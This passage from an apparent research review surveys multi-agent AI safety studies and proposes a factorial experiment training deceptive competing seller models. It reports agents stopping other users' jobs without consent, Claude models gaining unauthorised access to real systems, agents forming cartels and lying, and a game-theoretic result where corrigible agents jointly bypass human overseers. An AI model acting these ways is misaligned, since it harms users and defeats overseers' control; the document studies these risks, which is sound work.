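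Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap between single agents and teams in two of the three settings, so better training of a single model can make a team safer too. In the third setting, the recommender, it improved single agents and teams by the same amount, so the gap remained. Shen and colleagues did not find a similar gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 mini, but this is only weakly reassuring because GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics when it worked alone, and GPT-5 mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

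### Why the teams checked less

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) repeated the two software tasks with newer Claude models. One agent acted as project manager and divided the work among eight programmers.

In the sepsis task, treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The agents are told to produce a system that catches 95 per cent of sepsis cases and spends no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No system can do both, so the experiment measures which goal the agents give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, and a system must treat at least 27 of them to reach 95 per cent. Even if it discharges everyone else, the average cost is $1,445.

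Teams running on Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the recommender task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted these results from tests of one agent, or even from the same team's results on the other task.

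The gap also did not shrink steadily from one release to the next. Opus 4.5 had almost no gap on sepsis in the experiment by Shen and colleagues, but Opus 4.6 had a large one here. The teams were organised differently in the two experiments, which may explain part of the change.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because it could be somebody else's job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the sepsis transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the complete system, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Statistically adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points.

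That adjustment may overstate the importance of the three behaviours. Sonnet 4.6 had the outcome of each run before it read the transcripts, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each label with a quotation. On the recommender, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. In the best remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and one programmer was made responsible for the safety of the whole system, as an agent working alone is, with authority to change any file. This brought teams back into the single-agent range on sepsis, but left Opus 4.6 about 8 points short on the recommender.

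### Agents that serve different users

The members of those teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to competition by giving each agent its own user and making the users share a scarce resource. It compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

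| Shared resource | Coordinator | Team | Team after the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 95% |

In a fourth environment, where agents shared a food order or a booking, the coordinator honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the team did.

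The teams failed in different ways. With the computing budget, many agents in the larger teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a good group result can hide bad treatment of individual users.

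With shared orders, the problem was mostly timing. The agent placing the order almost always received a message about the special request, but the message was in its context before checkout in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases.

Each problem needed its own remedy. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added an agent that directed the others and ranked jobs by value. For the code queue, they told the agents the priority order and had a lead agent drop the last item. For shared orders, they blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. This rescued 73 per cent of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46 per cent when they simply reran them.

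The clinic remedy raises doubts about how much of the problem came from working in a team. It gave every agent instructions, including a rule to book urgent patients instead of offering alternatives such as a waiting list. These instructions corrected each agent's own habits, and the coordinator might have improved with the same instructions.

Other models had more trouble with divided information. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, GPT-5.6 Sol's team reached 93 per cent and its coordinator 97. When the facts arrived over several calls, which different agents could receive, the team fell to 57 per cent and the coordinator to 93.

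### Agents that wait alone but act together

An agent is corrigible if it accepts human correction, including being switched off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that a group of individually corrigible agents need not be corrigible as a group. In their model, each agent can act immediately, wait for human approval or switch off. An agent counts as individually corrigible if, when every other agent is off, waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching off.

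The simplest example comes from an earlier version of the paper. Two countries have AI systems that detect the same cyber threat, and Agrawal and colleagues give them these illustrative payoffs, with system 1's first:

| | System 2 acts | System 2 waits | System 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| System 1 waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| System 1 is off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

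If system 2 is off, system 1 gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits. If system 2 waits, system 1 gets 6 by waiting and 4 by acting, so waiting is still better. But if system 2 acts, system 1 gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting, because the delay gives the other country an advantage.

It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for both systems to wait, and also for both to act. System 1 does better by acting if it believes system 2 is more than two-thirds likely to act rather than wait. Two systems whose training led them to expect rivals to act could therefore both bypass their human overseers, even though each would pass a test with the other switched off.

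Whether individually corrigible agents form a corrigible group depends on how their actions combine. They always do if the value of both acting is the sum of the separate values, but otherwise they may not. In one example, an agent waits if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. Above 0.5, it acts rather than rely on a human who sometimes makes mistakes. It would wait if its action were worth 0.4 on its own. But if the other agent is also acting and the combination adds 0.15, the expected value rises to 0.55 and the agent acts without waiting.

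The proof assumes idealised agents that each choose once, at the same time and without communicating. Its definition is also strict, because a group counts as incorrigible if there is even one equilibrium in which an agent bypasses the human, however unlikely the agents are to reach it. The proof shows that individually safe agents can form an unsafe group, but the team experiments are better evidence that this happens with some language models.

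### What different kinds of training may encourage

Training models in groups could reduce these problems or create new ones. Anderson considers three kinds of group training. Laboratories are publicly known to use only one form of the first, in which agents learn to work under a coordinating agent, so much of his analysis is a forecast.

| Training | What it may encourage | Basis |
|---|---|---|
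| Cooperative | Following other agents into misconduct | Some evidence: OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face attack |
| Cooperative | Short messages that people cannot interpret | Forecast |
| Relative performance | Free-riding, false claims of credit, hiding work from other agents | Forecast |
| Competitive | Conflict, exploitation, seeking power over rivals | Some evidence: Anthropic's explanation of misconduct in Vending-Bench |
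| Competitive | Holding on to a goal despite human correction | Forecast |

In relative-performance training, several agents work on the same task and each earns a reward for its own contribution. An agent could then gain by making its contribution look larger or by hiding its methods so that others cannot copy them.

The evidence on competitive training is weaker than Anderson suggests, because Opus 4.8 still joined cartels after Anthropic removed the training it blamed for the misconduct. Piche and colleagues ran a more controlled test, in which agents rewarded for their own points became greedy, but the test used small models and simple games.

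Anderson also doubts that developers can solve these problems by adding another language model to penalise bad behaviour. If the behaviour still helps agents earn rewards, training may teach them to do it more subtly.

### What tests of one model do well

Group tests take a lot of time and compute. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that running all their formations once on the 74 scenarios in their benchmark takes about 370 hours and 5.4 billion tokens. Results also vary from run to run, so one pass is not enough. With a single agent, researchers can run many more repetitions and more easily change one thing at a time.

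A script can also reproduce some kinds of social pressure. In one case from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had correctly moved six data files, then returned to find notes that falsely blamed it for earlier mistakes. It confirmed that its work was right but still redirected the system to outdated copies. The written accusation was enough to cause this without a second agent. Similarly, a short script that requested every coin in Trust-and-Split would have exposed the weakness of the agents trained on shared rewards.

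Some group failures may be individual flaws that have more chances to do damage. A researcher could test whether a model will stop other people's jobs by giving one agent control of a computing cluster that is already running a stranger's work. Such a test might have distinguished Opus 5 from the GPT and Qwen models without the need to run whole teams. Some abilities may not need group tests either. Anderson cites results from Anthropic in which groups of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as single agents that used the same number of tokens.

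Tests of one model therefore work well for measuring abilities and reactions to known situations. They can show whether a model lies to get a discount, gives in to a false accusation or misuses its access to a server, and whether a change in training altered any of these habits. Scripted tests are less useful when nobody knows what the other side will do. The attackers trained by Piche and colleagues, for example, learned to misstate the rules of rock-paper-scissors, a tactic a researcher might not think to script. A test of one agent also can't show whether nine agents will each leave the final safety check to somebody else.

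## An experiment that separates training from competition

Testing models in groups can reveal behaviour that doesn't appear when one model is tested alone, but it rarely shows what caused that behaviour. If models from two companies form a cartel, the cause could be either model's training or the combination of the two. To separate these causes, researchers would have to vary a model's training and its rivals independently and test every combination (a factorial design).

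Two earlier experiments each did part of this. Piche and colleagues trained one base model under different objectives, but the agents they compared had all practised against copies of themselves. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained the same kind of naive learner against two different rivals. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner scored 1.00 with another naive learner and 0.10 with a shaper. They tested each learner only with the rival it had trained against, so nobody knows whether the exploited learner would also have cooperated with a stranger. The experiment proposed below combines the two approaches, and a laboratory could run it with a small open model.

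### A market with one or two sellers

Two sellers offer headphones to the same buyer for 20 rounds. In each round, a simulator gives each seller a production cost and a true battery life. The sellers can send each other a private message, and then each tells the buyer a battery life and a price. The buyer is a fixed program that picks the better offer or buys nothing. It finds out the true battery life after a purchase and trusts a seller less after a false claim.

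The simulator stores the true figures, so the researchers can count false claims without a judge. It also records profits, how far prices are above cost, and how much the buyer gains. The researchers should report these results separately, since Claude Opus 5.5 refused to join cartels but still lied to suppliers.

The game also works with one seller, because the buyer can refuse to buy. The one-seller version provides the no-rival comparison that El and Zou's experiment lacked.

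### Three objectives and four kinds of training partner

Every model starts as a copy of the same base model and learns with GRPO. If π_i is seller i's profit, π_j is its rival's profit and d_i is the number of false claims seller i makes, the three rewards are

own payoff: π_i

summed payoff: π_i + π_j

own payoff with a penalty for deception: π_i − λd_i

If the penalty λ exceeds anything a lie could gain, honesty is always the better choice and the rival can hardly affect how often the model lies. Experimenters should use a pilot to look for a value of λ at which lying is the better choice in some situations but not others. The summed payoff is also less benign here than in Trust-and-Split, because it leaves out the buyer and so rewards the sellers for keeping prices high together.

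Each objective is combined with four kinds of training partner:

| Training partner | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | – |
| Frozen copy of the base model | No partner | A rival is present |
| Learning copy with the same objective | Frozen copy | The rival learns |
| Learner with another objective | Learning copy | The rival has a different objective |

The last condition pairs each objective with each of the other two, so there are 15 kinds of trained model. The laboratory would run each combination with eight random seeds, for a total of 96 training runs. Half of these runs would train two models at once, so the experiment would produce 144 models.

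A lone seller's own payoff is the same as the summed payoff, because there is no other profit to add. Those 16 runs should differ only by chance, so if the two payoff groups look very different, something is wrong with the experiment.

Unlike a frozen copy, a learning copy changes over time and responds to the other model. An extra condition could separate these two differences by using saved checkpoints from a different run, in their original order, as the rival. That rival would change over time but could not adapt to its opponent.

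Some evidence suggests that a model's training partner affects its performance. In *GIFT* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded in 46 per cent of games of noughts and crosses after training against Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in 75 per cent after training against Qwen3-14B. The choice of partner had less effect on general benchmarks.

### Playing against strangers

After training, the researchers freeze every model and have it play all the others. These include models from different runs of the same condition, because partners that trained together may have learned habits that work only with each other.

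Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure of this problem called joint policy correlation. They trained pairs of small networks several times, changing only the random seed, then swapped partners between runs. The proportional loss is

(D − O) / D

where D is the average total score of partners that trained together and O is the average for partners from different runs. In a game of laser tag, D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, a loss of 34 per cent. On a larger map the loss was 72 per cent, but training against a mixture of other policies reduced it to 15 per cent. In an apple-gathering game that required little coordination, the loss was only 0.3 per cent.

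Newer agents can work much better with unfamiliar partners. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, networks trained by ordinary self-play scored 172 with their own partners and 36 with partners from other runs, a loss of 79 per cent. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* reports that programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 198 with their own partners and 191 with partners from other runs, a loss of under 4 per cent. But the models had been asked to write programs that would work with unfamiliar partners. When they were asked only to maximise their self-play score, the more capable models had larger gaps between the two scores.

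In the proposed market, the formula can be applied to the sellers' joint profit. A large loss could mean that a cartel formed during training falls apart when one member is replaced, so it would not necessarily be a bad result. The formula doesn't work for a zero-sum game, because D would be zero.

The models should also play more than one opponent from outside the experiment, because results against a single opponent can be misleading. In *TextCraft*, Artiles, Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 written advice based on its own games against simple programs in a strategy game. It then won 55 per cent of games against Claude Sonnet 5, which it had not played during training, but none against Claude Opus 5.

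A model's role can also matter. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to play hide-and-seek, a form of matching pennies in which the seeker tries to match the hider's choice. Against a kind of opponent used in training, the model's average score per match rose from −13.5 to +2.3 as the seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as the hider. Against GPT-5.4, it scored +1.9 as the seeker but −14.7 as the hider.

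### Own effect, rival effect and interaction

Suppose the researchers count false claims per 100 offers in games between models trained on their own payoff ("profit-trained") and models trained with the penalty ("penalised"). With invented numbers, the results for the model in each row might be:

| | Profit-trained rival | Penalised rival | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-trained model | 40 | 20 | 30 |
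| Penalised model | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Average | 26 | 14 | |

The own effect is the difference between the row averages, 30 − 10 = 20. The rival effect is the difference between the column averages, 26 − 14 = 12. The interaction is the amount by which the rival's effect depends on the model's own training:

(40 − 20) − (12 − 8) = 16

A profit-trained rival adds 20 false claims if the model is also profit-trained, but only 4 if the model is penalised.

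Self-play would show only the 40 and the 8. Their difference, 32, is the sum of the own effect and the rival effect, and more self-play could not separate the two effects.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. As a ratio, a profit-trained rival doubles the false claims of a profit-trained model and multiplies those of a penalised model by 1.5, which is a less striking contrast than the absolute increases of 20 and 4. The researchers should therefore choose a scale before they see the results.

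This table is about the rival a model faces in the final tests. To measure the lasting effect of the training partner, the researchers would put training partners in the columns and test every model against the same unseen opponents.

### Four predictions

The same kind of table can distinguish four predictions about what determines a model's behaviour. The numbers, again invented, are false claims per 100 offers. Each column heading gives the model's training first and its rival's second.

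| Prediction | Profit, profit | Profit, penalised | Penalised, profit | Penalised, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own training dominates | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| The rival dominates | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| The two interact | 40 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Competition erases initial differences | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The last prediction is about change over time, so one row isn't enough to test it. Early checkpoints should still differ by objective, and the differences should later disappear only in models that trained with a rival. If they also disappear in models that trained alone, longer training is a better explanation than competition.

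The two effects could also be additive. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) found preliminary signs of this in the cooperative card game Hanabi, where teams of Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini scored between the two models' self-play averages of 14.9 and 11.3.

In Trust-and-Split, agents rewarded for their own points were honest about their hands after self-play but learned to mislead GPT-OSS-120B, which is a reason to expect the training partner to have at least some effect. Piche and colleagues used only this reward against GPT-OSS-120B, so the result cannot show whether the partner's effect depends on the objective.

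### Exploitability

Even a large tournament may not include the opponent that would do a model the most damage. Exploitability measures how much a player could gain by switching to the best possible reply. Lanctot and colleagues use a version called NashConv, which adds up, for every player,

(best score the player could get by changing only its own policy) − (its present score)

Low exploitability does not guarantee a good outcome. NashConv is zero at a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma with Garcia Segura and colleagues' payoffs, two players that always defect have a NashConv of 0, while two that always cooperate have a NashConv of 2 a round, because each could earn 4 points instead of 3 by defecting alone.

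A trained attacker like the ones Piche and colleagues used can approximate the best reply to a language model, which nobody can compute exactly. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) points out that the amount of training the attacker needs is also informative, because two agents can be equally exploitable in theory while one is much harder to learn to exploit.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes this kind of test on Solly, an AI trained to play the bluffing game Liar's Poker. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units a round. Attackers earned about 1.0 against a very early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later ones, so Solly had become harder to exploit, but the attackers still made a profit.

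These figures are lower bounds, so every model in the proposed experiment would face several attackers with the same training budget. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) used two kinds of attacker for each agent. Researchers running the experiment should report both the attacker's gain and the model's loss, because in a mixed-motive game an attacker can sometimes earn more without hurting anyone.

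### Contests between early and late checkpoints

The score between two rivals can stay flat while both improve, so the experiment also needs games between checkpoints from different times. Biologists run similar tests on hosts and parasites that evolve together, freezing samples and later pairing organisms from different times. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* describes one case in which bacteria were most resistant to viruses from their past and least resistant to viruses from 15 bacterial generations in their future.

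The laboratory could do the same with checkpoints saved at fixed points in training. Suppose seller A's early, middle and late checkpoints all play seller B's middle checkpoint. These invented win rates illustrate two patterns that *Population size impacts host–pathogen coevolution* describes in biology:

| Seller A's checkpoint | Steady improvement | Adaptation to the current rival |
|---|---|---|
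| Early | 30% | 35% |
| Middle | 50% | 60% |
| Late | 70% | 40% |

In the last column, A learns to beat the current version of B, then loses some of that ability as B changes. Playing all of A's checkpoints against all of B's would show whether this pattern holds throughout training. The same games can also show whether A becomes less honest as it improves, or only against a particular version of B.

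The researchers must not choose checkpoints by their performance in the final tests. *EpiAgent* (2026), which trains language-model agents through self-play, chooses checkpoints by their results during training, without using any evaluation opponent.

### Why the training run is the unit of replication

Thousands of games can give a false impression of precision if they come from only a few training runs. If one run happens to produce a greedy model, all of that model's games will reflect the same accident. Education researchers face a similar problem when they test a teaching method on whole classes. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, warn against treating students in the same class as independent observations. Their correction is

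design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of games per run, and ICC is the intracluster correlation, the share of total variation that comes from differences between runs. Dividing the number of games by the design effect gives the number of independent games that would provide as much information. The table uses an ICC of 0.1.

| Runs | Games per run | Total games | Design effect | Equivalent independent games |
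|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 2,048 | 26.5 | 77 |
| 8 | 2,560 | 20,480 | 256.9 | 80 |
| 16 | 128 | 2,048 | 13.7 | 149 |
| 32 | 64 | 2,048 | 7.3 | 281 |

The first row uses the eight runs and 256 games per run from Piche and colleagues' experiment, but its correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. Playing ten times as many games would add almost no information, while using four times as many runs would more than triple it with the same total number of games. The true correlation may well be higher than 0.1, since two of their eight Advantage Alignment runs became greedy. At a correlation of 0.5, the 2,048 games would provide only as much information as 16 independent games.

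A design effect of 26.5 means that the usual standard error, calculated as if every game were independent, is about five times too small. Large underestimates are not unusual in AI testing. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, cites corrected standard errors more than three times as large as the uncorrected ones.

Eight runs per condition would reveal only large effects. By Naqvi and colleagues' formula, comparing two conditions with eight runs each has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations, measured across runs. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with the same probability would require 63 runs per condition. The factorial design makes the own effect easier to detect, because every run with a given objective contributes to the estimate. In a two-by-two table, detecting an interaction the same size as the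 own effect takes about four times as many runs.

Averages can also hide runs that fail completely. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained agents 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. In one task about 30 per cent of the PPO runs failed, but those runs fell outside one standard deviation of the average. The laboratory should therefore plot every run. Even then, if a failure affects one run in ten, there is a 43 per cent chance that a set of eight runs will not include it.

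Two models that learn against each other count as one run, because each has influenced the other. In the final tests, a game's result also depends on two training histories, which a statistical model can represent as

score = average + own training + rival's training + interaction + own run + rival's run + chance

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends stating such a model explicitly and shows how a mixed model can separate sources of variation. With so few runs, the usual formulas for error bars may be unreliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the normal approximation behind them when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. One alternative is to shuffle the condition labels among the runs many times and count how often the shuffled labels give a difference at least as large as the real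 one.

Because extra games between the same two models add so little, it is better to play a few games between many pairs. The 144 models form 10,296 pairs, so ten games per pair would total about 103,000.

### Controls

Every model needs the same base checkpoint and prompts, and equal numbers of weight updates and generated tokens. The laboratory should match these numbers per model, since a run with two learners uses about twice as much compute as a run with one. It should also keep the update schedule the same. In *EpiAgent*, changing how often training switched gave average rewards of 0.041, 0.181 and 0.039 at three settings, although those figures have no error bars.

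Models should not know which rival they face. Neutral names would prevent a model from relying on a company's reputation or on knowing that it is playing a copy. Hiding this information could substantially affect how well a model predicts its rival. When Xie and colleagues withheld the opponent's type and settings from one of their models, its prediction error rose from 0.012 to 0.052. By contrast, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) told models that their opponent was very weak, very capable or cutting-edge, and most models' cheating rates changed by less than one standard error. A small additional test with the identities revealed would show whether they matter in this market.

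The final tests should include games the models have not trained on, such as a market with three sellers, a market with a different buyer or a negotiation over shared goods. NIST distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on similar questions in general. Similarly, results from one new game would not be enough to support a claim about competition in general. The new games should also stay private. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, a programme announced in July 2026 tests models on data their developers cannot see.

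False battery figures can be identified without a judge, but a message can mislead without containing a wrong number. Several language models from different families, none of them involved in the training, should therefore assess the messages without knowing how the sellers were trained. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI-testing bodies, also recommends checking automatic graders for bias and comparing a sample of their scores with human judgements.

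Containment matters because the laboratory may deliberately produce deceptive models. The market needs no internet access or real accounts, and the laboratory should check from inside the system before each run that it has neither. Telling a model it is in a simulation is not enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because a test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic says the models had been told they had no internet access.

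### What the results would say about frontier models

The experiment could show that a training objective changes how one small model competes. The effect might be different in a frontier model, because more capable models in the *Overcooked* results adapted more closely to their own partners when asked to maximise self-play. Repeating the experiment with larger models from several families would show whether the effect grows, shrinks or reverses.

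The experiment also could not explain a difference between a Claude model and a GPT model, because their training differs in too many ways at once. A developer could repeat part of the experiment on its own model by changing one stage of training, but dozens of full training runs at that scale would be extremely expensive. Changing only the last stage would be cheaper, but it would miss any effect of earlier training.

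The final tests also use frozen weights. A deployed agent might keep notes, rewrite its tools or continue training while its rivals do the same. Longer contests could add these kinds of improvement one at a time. A frontier model might also recognise that the market is a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did with its vending business. Experiments with a small model that never recognises this cannot show how it would change the result.
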